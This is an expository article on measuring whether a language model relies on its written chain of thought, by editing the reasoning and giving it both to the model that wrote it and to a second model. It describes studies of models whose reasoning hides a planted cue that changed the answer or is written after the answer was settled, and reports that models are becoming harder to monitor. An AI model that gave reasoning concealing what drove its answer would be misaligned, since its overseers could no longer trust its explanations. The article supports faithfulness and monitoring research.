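# Testing whether a model relies on its written reasoning by editing that reasoning and giving it to another model

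## What the test compares

A chain of thought is the text in which a language model works through a problem before it gives a final answer. Some models write one because the user asks them to think step by step, others because their training rewarded it. The steps often improve the answer. They also look like an explanation of how the model reached it, and many researchers treat them as one. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, used a language model to classify 1,000 papers on the subject. They estimated that 21.7% of the papers base a method or a safety argument on the assumption that the chain accurately describes the model's internal computation. The classification put 14 of the 35 medical papers in the sample in this group.

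Researchers can partly test that assumption by altering the chain of thought, having the model answer from the altered version and checking whether its answer changes. This approach goes back to *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023). The two-model version also gives the altered text to a second model and compares how much each model's answers change.

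### Changing the reasoning before the answer exists

The method works because a language model generates one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time and each new token joins the input for the next round. Raschka, a machine-learning researcher and author, gives an example in which the model receives "Every effort moves you" and computes a score for each token in its vocabulary. If the selection rule picks a comma, the program appends it, and the next round starts from the longer text.

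When a model produces its answer, its own reasoning is part of the input, in the same form as the question. Programs store some intermediate results for tokens already processed, to save work, but they can rebuild these from the text at any time. If a researcher changes a number in the reasoning and reruns the model, the old number is no longer in the reasoning or the stored results, but the question is unchanged.

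Researchers commonly use a prefill to give an edited chain to a model. They place the text in the model's own turn, as if the model had written it, and the model continues from where the text stops. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* presented this as a way for developers to fix the format of a reply. Prefilling the reasoning itself requires access that the makers of leading closed models tend to withhold. Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) used four open models in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* because the programming interfaces of proprietary frontier models do not support prefilling a chain. Anthropic, for example, returns Claude's reasoning to outside developers in encrypted blocks, which they cannot edit as plain text.

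*Unreliable narrators* (2026), an explainer from the Canadian AI institute Amii, states that a model cannot tell when someone has tampered with its chain of thought. Experiments by Napa and colleagues come close to supporting this. The researchers modified half of the chains, warned the models that this might have happened, and asked them whether it had. Accuracy was mostly only a little above the 50% expected from guessing, and on two of the three question sets this held for most models even when the second half of the chain was missing. Without the warning, accuracy was at chance. The models did better with crude edits when they knew that a step didn't belong and had to find it, locating an irrelevant step between 42.5% and 89.5% of the time. These results cover only what models report when asked. A model may fail to report an edit and still respond to it, for instance by going back to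 the correct number without comment.

### Causal dependence and faithfulness

An answer *causally depends* on a chain of thought if a different chain would have led to a different answer. A chain is *faithful* to the extent that it accurately describes the process that produced the answer. Some papers define faithfulness as causal dependence, but each can occur without the other. *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2025) reports both cases in one set of experiments.

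The researchers added a cue to multiple-choice questions, such as a line saying that a Stanford professor favours a certain option. They picked that option at random and kept the cases in which the model switched to it. Then they measured the probability that the model assigned to its final answer after each step of its written reasoning.

One of the models was R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small model trained on the output of a stronger one. On commonsense questions it produced chains that never acknowledged the cue, although the cue had changed the answer. As a description of what happened, those chains fail. Yet the probability of the cued option climbed as the steps accumulated, so the chain was helping to carry the model there. This is dependence without faithfulness. QwQ-32B, a larger reasoning model, supplied the opposite case on graduate-level science questions. Its chains acknowledged that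 the cue had decided the answer, but the probability of that answer was already high before the first step and stayed roughly level. The acknowledgement was accurate and the chain made little difference. (Faithfulness here has a narrow sense, namely whether the chain admits one influence that the experimenters had planted. A chain could pass that check and misdescribe everything else.)

An editing test measures whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) splits faithfulness into three requirements: the reasoning must determine the answer, it must capture everything in the prompt that bears on the answer, and changing the reasoning must change the answer. Edits test only the third requirement. Barez and colleagues likewise hold that reasoning whose steps affect the answer may still be unfaithful, because it may not mention other influences.

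The rest of faithfulness is harder to test, because nobody can observe the model's true process and compare the written reasoning with it. Lanham and colleagues name this as a key limitation of their own tests. In *FAITHCOT-BENCH*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried to work around it by having two experts label more than 1,000 chains according to visible signs of trouble, such as skipped steps. The labels are useful, but the experts were judging text and could not see the computation either. A correct answer does not show that the reasoning is faithful, since 185 of 1,183 chains led to a correct answer and were still labelled unfaithful.

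### An example with eggs

In an invented example, a model is asked how many eggs a shop has left if it starts with 3 boxes of 12 eggs and 5 eggs break. The model writes, "3 boxes of 12 eggs make 36. 5 break, so 31 are left."

A researcher changes 36 to 46 and cuts the text off after "5 break, so", since a surviving "31" would hand the old answer to any model that got the chain. Anyone who follows the edited text now arrives at 41. The researcher gives it back to the model that produced the original chain, the *writer*, and asks for an answer at once. The writer answers 31. The researcher then performs a *transplant*, which means placing the chain in the context of a model that did not write it. This second model, the *reader*, gets the same question and the same edited text, and answers 41. (Papers have other names for the two roles. Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning that Travels*,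 call them provider and receiver; Aggarwal, Mishra and Awekar (2026), in *Evaluating Chain-of-Thought Reasoning through Reusability and Verifiability*, call them thinker and executor.)

The reader's answer of 41 shows that the text pointed to 41, but the writer answered 31. This difference is not enough to conclude that the 31 came from somewhere other than the chain and that the writer never relied on its written steps.

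Other explanations are possible. The writer may have relied on the original chain but recomputed 3 × 12 from the question once the chain contained an error. It may have had several ways to reach 31, including the chain. The edited line may be so unlike the writer's own output that the writer's response to it reveals little about how it normally works. Or the difference may come from the reader, which may be a weaker model that copies a mistake a stronger one would correct.

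All of these are plausible. Barez and colleagues describe a chain of reasoning that gives the hypotenuse of a triangle as 16 and a few lines later uses the correct value, 13, without noting the change. Their example of several routes to one answer is the square root of 144, which a model might recall, calculate, and match to similar problems in its training data, all at the same time. Removing one route then leaves the answer unchanged, even if the model was using that route.

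*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) reports that a simple probe, a small classifier fitted to a model's internal activity, can identify the final answer before the model has written any of its chain. If the writer's activity already encoded 31 at that stage, the egg result may have played no part in producing the answer. But the answer could still be open to revision, and only changing the chain would show whether it is.

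The word "relied" is also ambiguous. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) distinguishes whether a model needs its chain from whether a wrong chain constrains what the model produces next. The writer might be unable to solve the problem without writing anything down, yet still be able to recover from an incorrect 46 in its chain. Altering a single number cannot distinguish these two kinds of reliance, so the test needs more than one condition.

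### The four conditions

Each model answers every question four times. The three chains in the table all stop at the same point, just before the result.

| Condition | Text supplied with the question | What the writer's answer shows | What the reader's answer shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | None | Whether the writer can reach 31 without a chain | Whether the reader can solve the problem unaided |
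| Original chain | "3 boxes of 12 eggs make 36. 5 break, so" | The writer's reference answer | The reader's reference answer, and whether it can use the chain at all |
| Placebo edit | "3 boxes of 12 eggs make thirty-six. 5 break, so" | How easily the answer moves when the meaning stays the same | The same for the reader |
| Material edit | "3 boxes of 12 eggs make 46. 5 break, so" | Whether the answer moves when the implied result changes | Whether the altered text leads another model to 41 |

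The reference point is the answer a model gives from the original chain. The question-only answer would be a poor substitute, because supplying any text can change a model's answer. *Position, Not Provenance* (Bhowal and Mahanta, 2026) tested two models that answer questions about medical images. It edited one clinical detail in each model's reasoning, for example changing "left" to "right". Before any edit, showing the models their own reasoning as evidence changed 10.5% of LLaVA-Med's answers and 18.0% of MedGemma's, compared with their answers from the image and question alone. A researcher who used the question-only answer as the reference would have attributed those changes to the edit.

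The placebo edit controls for answers that change because the wording changed or because the model picks its tokens partly at random. In the same study, paraphrases that kept every clinical fact changed 1.7% of LLaVA-Med's answers and 2.8% of MedGemma's. These rates are low, but other models or longer chains may not match them, so each model needs its own placebo rate.

For one model, let *M* be the share of questions on which the material edit produces a different answer from the original chain, and let *P* be the same share for the placebo edit. Then:

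**Net sensitivity:** *S* = *M* − *P*

With both models tested on the same edited chains, the comparison between them is:

**Writer-reader gap:** *G* = *S*(reader) − *S*(writer)

A positive gap means that the edits changed the reader's answers more often than the writer's. *G* doesn't show how often either model followed the edits, because it is zero both when the two models follow every edit and when they ignore every edit. It also counts all changed answers equally. A reader that answered 17 to the edited egg problem would add as much to *M* as one that answered 41, even though 17 doesn't follow from the edited text. Bhowal and Mahanta therefore score an answer by whether it moves to the value that the edit implies. The two scoring methods agree on yes-or-no questions, where only one other answer is possible, but they can differ on numerical questions, so it is worth recording both.

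### Why a second model

The writer could still answer 31 for two reasons, and a researcher can't tell which from the answer alone. The edit may have changed what the text implies without changing the writer's answer, or it may not have changed what the text implies at all. The second case can easily happen. If the chain had gone on to "36 − 5" and the researcher had changed only the first 36, the text would contradict itself and no longer clearly imply 41.

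Bhowal and Mahanta require the language model that makes each edit to predict the answer that "a reader would give from the edited reasoning alone", and they drop the item if the edit would not change the answer. Giving the reasoning to another model shows what a reader actually answers. If that model answers 31 from both the original chain and the placebo but 41 from the material edit, then the altered number was enough to change at least one model's answer.

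An answer of 31 leaves the edit unconfirmed but doesn't show that it was faulty, because the reader also has the question and can recompute 3 × 12 itself. A reader that answers 41 may have done so only because it could not do the sum. The question-only baseline checks for this. If the reader answers 31 from the question alone and 41 from the edited chain, the edited text has overridden an answer the reader could reach without it.

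## Choosing the questions and the models

The egg question would be a poor choice for a real experiment. Current models can work out 3 × 12 − 5 without writing anything down, so a model may answer 31 whatever the chain contains. Before editing any text, a researcher has to find questions where the chain could affect the answer, decide which of them to count, and pick a reader whose answers will be informative.

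### Accuracy without the chain

The researcher first measures a question-only baseline for both models, asking for an immediate answer several times per question because a single correct answer could be a lucky guess. Multiple-choice scores also need a correction for guessing. If a model solves a share *k* of the questions and guesses evenly among four options on the rest, its accuracy is *k* + (1 − *k*)/4, so a score of 40% means that it solves only 20%.

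High question-only accuracy reduces the test's power, or its chance of detecting a real effect. Suppose the writer can solve 180 of 200 questions without a chain, and no edit changes those answers. Dependence can then show up only on the other 20. If material edits change 10 of those 20 answers and placebos change none, net sensitivity over the whole set is 5%, which makes the writer look as if it ignores its chain. Reporting the 20 questions separately is more informative because it shows a net sensitivity of 50% where the writer needed the chain, but the margin of error is about 22 points either way.

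The assumption in this example is extreme, since a model may follow an edited chain away from an answer it could have reached from the question alone. Question-only accuracy can be used to identify which questions to report separately, but for this reason it can't serve as a correction factor.

Questions that a model cannot solve unaided are becoming harder to find. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests new models before their release, and AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a decline in several of the properties that make models possible to oversee. In the accompanying technical report, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, add that some of them are weakening faster than the institute had expected. One of its measurements bears directly on the editing test. According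 to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without written working that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The hardest problems that earlier models managed in this way would take the same student about 6 minutes. (Both times are estimates of difficulty and not how long the models took.)

A set of ten-minute problems would have suited an editing test on any of the earlier models but may now be too easy for GPT-6 Astra. If a researcher ran the same set on both generations and found that edits changed the newer model's answers less, the result could be correct for those problems but might not hold for harder ones, where the newer model may need its written reasoning as much as the older models did. Harder problems have drawbacks too, because they tend to produce longer chains of reasoning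 and their difficulty may also affect how far an inserted error spreads.

*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang et al., OpenAI, 2026) traces part of the improvement to pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text. Models that predicted text better after this stage, as measured by lower perplexity, also reasoned better without a chain. Some architecture changes helped too. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects more evidence for the link with perplexity. If the link holds, ability without a chain will keep rising as developers improve pretraining, even if nobody aims for it, so a question set that works this year will need a new baseline next year.

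### Keeping only the correct answers

Researchers often drop the questions that the model originally got wrong. This makes the test easier to run, because it is easier to insert an error into a correct chain, and a change from a right answer to a wrong one is easy to score. But edits may affect the model's answers differently on the remaining questions than on the dropped ones. Pan and Pan (2026) derive the exact size of the error this selection causes in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*.

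For each question, let *C* be 1 if the model's original answer was correct and 0 otherwise, and let *A* be 1 if the answer changes as it should after the edit and 0 otherwise. Then E[*C*] = P(*C* = 1) is the model's accuracy, and E[*A*] is the share of all questions on which its answer changes as it should. Because *AC* is 1 only when both are 1, the share among correctly answered questions is E[*AC*]/E[*C*].

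The selection gap is this share minus the share for all questions:

gap = E[*AC*]/E[*C*] − E[*A*]

Putting both terms over E[*C*] gives:

gap = (E[*AC*] − E[*A*]E[*C*]) / E[*C*]

The top line is the definition of the covariance of *A* and *C*, which is positive when the two tend to equal 1 on the same questions. So:

**Selection gap = Cov(*A*, *C*) / P(*C* = 1)**

For example, a model might answer 60 of 100 questions correctly and respond properly to the edit on 36 of those 60 and 12 of the other 40. Its rate of proper responses is then 48% on all questions and 60% on the ones it answered correctly, a gap of 12 points. The formula gives the same result: (0.36 − 0.48 × 0.60) / 0.60 = 0.12. The formula follows from algebra alone, so it holds however the model works. The gap is zero if the model answers every question correctly, or if its responses to edits are unrelated to whether it answered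 correctly.

To measure the gap in practice, Pan and Pan built arithmetic tasks in which later values depend on earlier ones. They changed one intermediate value in a task, had a program recompute the correct result, and counted a response as proper if it reached that result. They tested four models from the Chinese developers ZhipuAI and DeepSeek.

| Model | Questions | Accuracy | Proper responses, all questions | Proper responses, correct ones only | Selection gap in points (95% interval) |
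|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 100 | 79.0% | 44.0% | 45.6% | +1.6 (−3.4 to +6.6) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 200 | 66.5% | 55.5% | 57.9% | +2.4 (−2.6 to +7.2) |
| GLM-5.3 | 1,000 | 51.5% | 50.7% | 58.1% | +7.4 (+4.3 to +10.4) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 300 | 48.3% | 52.7% | 58.6% | +6.0 (+0.2 to +11.8) |

All four gaps are positive, but only those for GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash are statistically distinguishable from zero on their own. Pan and Pan counted missing or unreadable answers as failures. When they left those answers out, every gap shrank but stayed positive.

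Part of the gap is associated with difficulty. The questions that GLM-5.3 got right tended to have fewer operations that an edit could alter, and it also responded properly more often on such questions. Differences in the number of operations account for 42.8% of its gap, or about 3.1 of the 7.4 points, but this doesn't establish that difficulty caused the gap. When Pan and Pan sorted the same records by how far the edit moved the correct result, the share fell to 26.6%.

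The 7.4 points may not carry over to a test that edits the chain, because Pan and Pan edited the task. Even the sign could differ. To respond properly in their tasks, the model has to calculate a new result, and a model that was right the first time is more likely to manage it. When the error is in the chain, the more skilful response may be to ignore it. Keeping only the questions a writer gets right could therefore make it look less sensitive than it is, because they include questions it can solve unaided.

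The formula also applies here, because *A* can be any quantity that has a value for each question. For the writer-reader gap, each model's score on a question is 1 if the material edit changed its answer and 0 if not, minus 1 if the placebo changed it. *D* is the reader's score minus the writer's, and the gap is the average of *D*. Keeping only the questions that the writer got right shifts the gap by Cov(*D*, *C*)/P(*C* = 1). A filter based on one model's accuracy can therefore create or hide a difference between the two models, even though both face the same questions.

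Filters for questions and chains vary a good deal between studies. In one of the 18 papers that Pan and Pan reviewed, Bogdan and colleagues used only correct chains for one set of questions and a balance of correct and incorrect ones for another. Tutek and colleagues kept questions on which a model gave the same answer with and without a chain. In an editing test, that rule would select the questions on which the chain had made no difference to the answer.

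Accuracy can still distort the result when the filter is dropped. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (Bentham, Stringham and Marasović, 2024) gave an earlier warning of this. It measures how often a model gives the same answer with and without its chain, averaged over the whole dataset. A model that is right 90% of the time both with and without its chain must give the same answer on at least 80% of the questions, however much it uses the chain, so high agreement may show only that the questions were easy.

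Pan and Pan recommend using every question if the response to the edit can be scored on all of them. The editing test usually allows this, because net sensitivity compares a model's answer after an edit with its answer from the original chain and so doesn't require a correct answer. A researcher who still wants the filter can report the result with and without it, along with the accuracy of both models.

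### Which model should read the chain

Using a weaker model as the reader is the easiest way to get a large writer-reader gap, but that gap is also the hardest to interpret. The reader may follow the edited text only because it can't check it. *CoT-X*, a study of passing reasoning between models, included a small DeepSeek model that scored 13.9% on a Japanese medical exam with five options per question, where guessing would give 20%. A reader that weak has no answer of its own for an edit to override. A weak reader may also fail to follow a sound chain. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a chain can read coherently and still skip steps that only strong models can fill in. If the reader does no better with the original chain than with the question alone, its response to an edited version means little.

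A stronger reader can fill in those steps, but it is also more likely to recompute the answer, so a small gap is then weak evidence about the chain. If it still follows the edit, its answer is stronger evidence than the same answer from a weak reader.

For most purposes the best reader is a model about as capable as the writer. The two should match in question-only accuracy as well as in their usual benchmark scores, since models that do equally well with a chain may differ widely without one. Even with equal question-only accuracy, they may solve different questions. If each solves 60% of the questions, both may solve as few as 20% of the full set. It helps to sort the questions into those that both models solve unaided, those that only one solves and those that neither solves, and to compare the models within each group. Because each group is a selected sample, the result for all questions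 should be reported as well.

Reasoning text may be more familiar to a model from the same family as the one that wrote it, meaning a model by the same developer with similar training. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Reasoning Relay* on 5,000 mathematics problems. They cut chains of reasoning by Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.1-70B at three points and had a smaller model from each family finish them. Working from the beginning, the small Gemma model solved 36.3% of the problems and the small Llama model solved 47.8%.

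| Writer | Share of the chain supplied | Accuracy when Gemma-3-1B continues | Accuracy when Llama-3.1-8B continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 25% | 41.8% | 43.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 50% | 49.9% | 53.2% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 75% | 55.3% | 63.8% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 25% | 36.2% | 42.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 50% | 38.5% | 46.3% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 42.0% | 50.1% |

(The shares refer to the writer's cumulative log-probability, a running total of how likely it found each token, and not to length.)

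The results of Lu and colleagues support a weaker claim than their conclusion that a shared model family plays a decisive role. The small Llama model did better than the small Gemma model in every row, including on Gemma's own chains, as its higher starting accuracy would suggest. The effect of family is therefore measured by how much larger Llama's lead was on Llama's chains than on Gemma's. With a quarter of the chain supplied, the lead was 6.0 points on Llama's chains and 1.8 on Gemma's. This 4.2-point difference combines the benefit to both readers, so a family match added about 2 points per reader on average. It added about the same with half the chain supplied, and nothing with three quarters. The choice of writer mattered more. With three quarters supplied, both readers scored 13 to 14 points higher from Gemma's chains than from Llama's, although the Llama writer is many times larger.

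*CoT-X* (2025) reports more reliable transfer within families as well. It used four DeepSeek-R1 and four Qwen3 models on 7,501 medical exam questions. Larger writers produced more useful chains, and larger readers made better use of them. DeepSeek's chains helped Qwen readers more than Qwen's chains helped DeepSeek readers. That difference may have little to do with the chains, because the Qwen models were far better at medical questions. Qwen3-8B beat DeepSeek-R1-7B by over 40 points when each worked alone. Another Qwen model summarised the chains before most readers received them, which probably removed some of the differences in style. Both studies measured accuracy, not sensitivity to edits, so they can help in choosing which pairs to try but don't estimate the writer-reader gap.

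### Letting each model take both roles

*CoT-X* had all eight models write chains and read every model's chains, which gave 8 × 8 = 64 writer-reader pairs. This crossed design is worth using even with two models, X and Y. In an ordinary test, X writes all the chains, and both models answer from the edited versions. Suppose net sensitivity is 20% for X and 50% for Y. Y may be easily swayed by whatever it reads, or X may treat its own text differently from other text. Running the test again with Y's chains can distinguish these explanations, as the invented figures below show.

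| Writer and reader | Y is easily swayed | Each model resists its own text | X's chains are influential |
|---|---|---|---|
| X writes, X reads | 20% | 20% | 50% |
| X writes, Y reads | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Y writes, X reads | 20% | 50% | 20% |
| Y writes, Y reads | 50% | 20% | 20% |

The figures for X's chains are the same in the "easily swayed" and "resists its own text" columns, so a researcher needs Y's chains to tell the two cases apart. The last column covers a different mistake. A researcher who saw only that Y follows X's edited chains half the time might call Y gullible, even though X follows them just as often.

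Real results will mix these patterns. Write *S*(X,Y) for the net sensitivity when X writes and Y reads. If the influences simply add up, each one can be worked out from the four results:

- How much more easily Y is swayed than X: ½[*S*(X,Y) + *S*(Y,Y) − *S*(X,X) − *S*(Y,X)]
- How much more influential X's chains are than Y's: ½[*S*(X,X) + *S*(X,Y) − *S*(Y,X) − *S*(Y,Y)]
- The effect of reading one's own text: ½[*S*(X,X) + *S*(Y,Y) − *S*(X,Y) − *S*(Y,X)]

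These come to 30 points, 0 and 0 in the "easily swayed" column, and 0, 0 and −30 in the "resists its own text" column.

With only two models, we can't check whether the influences add together. The own-text figure is also an average, so it would be the same whether both models had a moderate effect or X had a strong one and Y had none. It includes any benefit from a shared style or family as well. A third model from X's family would help, because if it responds to X's chains as X does, the effect comes from the family rather than from X reading its own text.

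Some evidence suggests that the own-text effect will be small. Napa and colleagues found no significant difference between how well models detected edits to their own chains and edits to other models' chains. That result covers only detection, so the effect on answers still needs measuring.

The extra computation is moderate. With two models, each question needs two answers from the question alone and twelve from chains, before any repeats. The twelve come from four writer-reader pairs, each tested with an original chain, a placebo edit and a material edit.

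### Access to closed models

In a crossed design, the researcher must read each model's raw chain and put an edited version back in that model's own turn. Providers of leading closed models restrict both. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes the main providers' documentation as of 22 May 2026. OpenAI returned summaries of its models' reasoning and a count of the tokens used, but not the reasoning itself. Anthropic's documentation listed settings for the full text and for a summary, but its Fable and Mythos models omitted the reasoning by default. A summary cannot replace the chain, because the model did not produce its answer from the summary.

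The other obstacle is prefilling, which Napa and colleagues say proprietary frontier models do not support. Their statement also dates from May 2026, and providers change these settings, so anyone planning a test should check the documentation for the exact model.

A closed model can still act as a reader if the researcher pastes the chain into the user's message, as Lu and colleagues did with their open models. But if the writer gets the same text as a prefill, the two models differ both in whether they wrote the text and in where it appears. Pasting the chain into the user's message for both models removes the difference in placement, but then the writer no longer receives the text as its own reasoning.

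Most published results therefore come from open-weight models, which researchers can download and run themselves. GPT-6 Astra is one of the most interesting models to test because it can solve hard problems without writing out its reasoning, but it is not open-weight, so only OpenAI could run the full test on it.

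## Editing the reasoning

After choosing the questions and the models, the researcher edits the chains. The egg question needs one more step to show how the edits differ. In the longer version, the shop starts with 3 boxes of 12 eggs, 5 eggs break, and the shop sells the rest for $2 each. The writer produces this chain when asked how much money the shop takes in: "3 boxes of 12 eggs make 36. 5 break, so 31 are left. 31 eggs at $2 each bring in $62."

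| Edit | Text after the edit | Answer the text leads to |
|---|---|---|
| Truncation after the first sentence | "3 boxes of 12 eggs make 36." | $62 |
| One inserted error, with the rest cut off | "3 boxes of 12 eggs make 46." | $82 |
| A step from another chain, with the rest cut off | "3 boxes of 12 eggs make 36. 9 break, so 27 are left." | $54 |
| Deletion of the second sentence | "3 boxes of 12 eggs make 36. 31 eggs at $2 each bring in $62." | $62 |

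Truncation and deletion remove information without pointing to a different answer. A model that correctly finishes the sum from the remaining text still gets $62, so these edits test whether the model needed the missing words. Inserting an error or swapping a step does point to a different answer, so only these two are material edits, and their net sensitivity is easier to interpret.

### Truncation

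To truncate a chain, the researcher cuts it off after a given number of sentences and asks for an immediate answer. The researcher does this for every length from no sentences to the full chain, so the egg chain, which has three sentences, gives four versions. The researcher then counts how often the answer matches the one from the full chain.

Suppose the writer already answers $62 after "3 boxes of 12 eggs make 36." It may have settled on $62 before writing anything, so the later sentences changed nothing. Or it may have taken 36 from the text and worked out the rest internally, in which case the chain did contribute. Removing every sentence helps separate these cases, because a writer that needs the 36 will often fail without it. The last cuts provide little evidence. Lanham and colleagues note that their model almost always stated its final answer in the last steps, so a version that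 keeps those steps usually already contains the answer.

The model in these experiments had 175 billion parameters and had been trained with human feedback to act as a helpful assistant. Lanham and colleagues gave it eight sets of multiple-choice questions, ranging from primary-school science to algebra, and sampled 100 chains of reasoning for each question. The chains averaged four sentences.

To summarise the effect of truncation in one number, they plotted the share of matching answers against the share of the chain supplied and measured the area over the curve (AOC). If *m*ₖ is the share of answers that match after *k* of *n* sentences, a simple approximation is:

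**AOC ≈ (1/*n*) × Σ [(1 − *m*ₖ₋₁) + (1 − *m*ₖ)] / 2, summed from *k* = 1 to *n***

For example, suppose a model sees zero, one, two, three or all four sentences of four-sentence chains, and its answers match its full-chain answers 40%, 50%, 70%, 90% and 100% of the time, respectively. The AOC is then 0.30. An AOC of 0 means cutting the chain short never changed an answer. Lanham and colleagues calculated the area separately for each chain length and averaged the results, giving common lengths more weight.

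### Inserting an error

The researcher changes a number or a fact in one step of the reasoning. If the answer stays the same, the model may have ignored the reasoning or corrected the error, or the changed step may have been irrelevant to the answer.

Lanham and colleagues automated the edit by giving a model without assistant training the question and one sentence of the reasoning, and having it write a version of that sentence containing a mistake. They replaced the original sentence with this version, discarded everything after it, and had the model being tested continue the reasoning from there and then answer. They estimated that at least 80% of the mistakes were plausible.

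One of their examples shows how multiple-choice options can hide an effect. The question states that 30% of a population own at least one television and that 24% of those owners have at least four, and asks what share of the population has at least four. The original chain multiplied the two figures and reached 7.2%, one of the options. After the edit changed 24% to 20%, the new chain reached 6%, which was not an option. The model chose 4.67%, so the test recorded a changed answer. But 7.2% is slightly closer to 6%, so if the model had picked the nearest option, the test would have recorded an unchanged answer even though the model had followed the error.

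| Question set | AOC, truncation | AOC, inserted error | Accuracy without a chain | Accuracy with a chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| MMLU (exams in 57 subjects) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.11 | 0.20 | 59% | 63% |
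| OpenBookQA (primary-school science) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82% | 84% |
| ARC Challenge (harder school science) | 0.05 | 0.11 | 88% | 90% |
| ARC Easy (easier school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

The model's answers depended heavily on the chain in algebra and hardly at all in easy science. Except on TruthfulQA, truncation scores were lower on tasks where the model was more accurate without a chain, as expected if edits mostly change answers that the model can't reach unaided. The amount of accuracy the chain adds predicts the scores less well. On LogiQA the chain added only about one point of accuracy, yet the scores were the second highest, and on HellaSwag the chain lowered accuracy but still influenced the model's answers.

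Inserted errors produced higher scores than truncation on every set. Part of the difference may come from randomness in how the model rewrote the rest of the chain, which could change the answer even without an inserted error. The scores are not corrected for this.

Lanham and colleagues also measured how often models of different sizes changed their answers when all of the written reasoning was removed. On seven of the eight sets, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer more often than the one with 175 billion. They took this as a sign that larger models produce less faithful reasoning, although the same pattern would appear if the larger model more often knew the answer without the reasoning.

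Researchers still use these tests to measure faithfulness. *CASE* (2026), for instance, scores chains by truncating them and by replacing them with dots, and counts more changed answers as greater faithfulness. In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) checked whether such scores can pick out a faithful explanation. They gave a model false facts so that two versions of it would reach the same answer for different reasons. When asked whether Rihanna is a singer, one version should answer no because it was given the fact that she is a researcher, and the other because it was given the fact that she is a lawyer. Each explanation is faithful to only one version, so a good measure should score the matching explanation higher.

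Over four tasks and two small models, truncation was right between 28.6% and 75.2% of the time and error insertion between 40.5% and 59.9%, while random guessing would be right half the time. The experimenters, not the models, supplied most of the explanations, so the result may not fully apply to a model's own chains of reasoning. Still, it supports treating these edits as a test of causal dependence only.

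The scores were much worse when Zaman and Srivastava recorded only whether the answer changed. Truncation then identified the faithful explanation 3.0% of the time on the fact-checking questions, compared with 75.2% when they used changes in the answer's probability. The low figure is mostly due to ties, which counted as failures, because truncating either explanation usually left the answer unchanged. Saving a model's probabilities along with its answers is therefore useful where they are available.

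### What to do with the rest of the chain

A researcher who inserts an error must decide what to do with the sentences after it, a decision that isn't needed with truncation. If the researcher changes 36 to 46 in the egg chain, there are four options.

| Treatment | Text after "3 boxes of 12 eggs make 46." | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Cut off | None | The model has to finish the calculation |
| Left as it was | "5 break, so 31 are left. 31 eggs at $2 each bring in $62." | The text contradicts itself and still gives the old answer |
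| Rewritten to match | "5 break, so 41 are left. 41 eggs at $2 each bring in $82." | The text is consistent and states the new answer |
| Regenerated by a model | Either of the two continuations above, or an open correction of the 46 | The text depends on the model that writes it |

Leaving the rest of the reasoning unchanged is the weakest edit, because two of the three sentences still support $62. Rewriting the rest removes the contradiction, but a model could then answer $82 by copying the last number without using any earlier step. Stopping the text at "41 eggs at $2 each bring in" prevents this copying and leaves the model only a short calculation.

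Regeneration produces the most natural text, but the model may repair the error as it writes. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) gives an example about what happens to a person who sees the full moon. In the edited step, the person turns into a wolf or werewolf. In the next step, the model dismissed a link with crime as an urban myth, and in the one after that it concluded that "nothing special happens from seeing a full moon". It did not mention the werewolf again, and its answer stayed the same.

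If the writer regenerates the chain after an edit and corrects the error, a comparison between the two models becomes misleading. The reader receives a text that ends with the correct conclusion, so an unchanged answer would make it look insensitive to an error that the writer had already undone. If each model regenerates its own version, the two answer from different texts. A fair comparison fixes the edited text once and gives it to both models. A program can do the rewriting for arithmetic, and a third model can do it for other subjects. Discarding the chains that the writer repaired would instead keep only the questions on which the writer tends to go along with errors.

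The same problem affects how we should interpret Radhakrishnan and colleagues' main results. They tested a model related to Claude 1.3 on 300 questions from each of four sets and compared three ways of reasoning. The first was an ordinary chain of thought. In the second, the model broke the question into subquestions and answered them one after another in a single text. In the third, called factored decomposition, it answered each subquestion in a separate context, without seeing the original question, and then used those answers to reach a final one.

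| Way of reasoning | Accuracy | Truncation score | Answers changed by an inserted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chain of thought | 86.0% | 10.8 | 9.6% |
| Subquestions in one text | 85.6% | 11.7 | 28.7% |
| Factored decomposition | 81.8% | 20.5 | 33.6% |

(The truncation score is again an area over the curve, on a scale up to 100. The last column averages over three randomly chosen positions for the error.)

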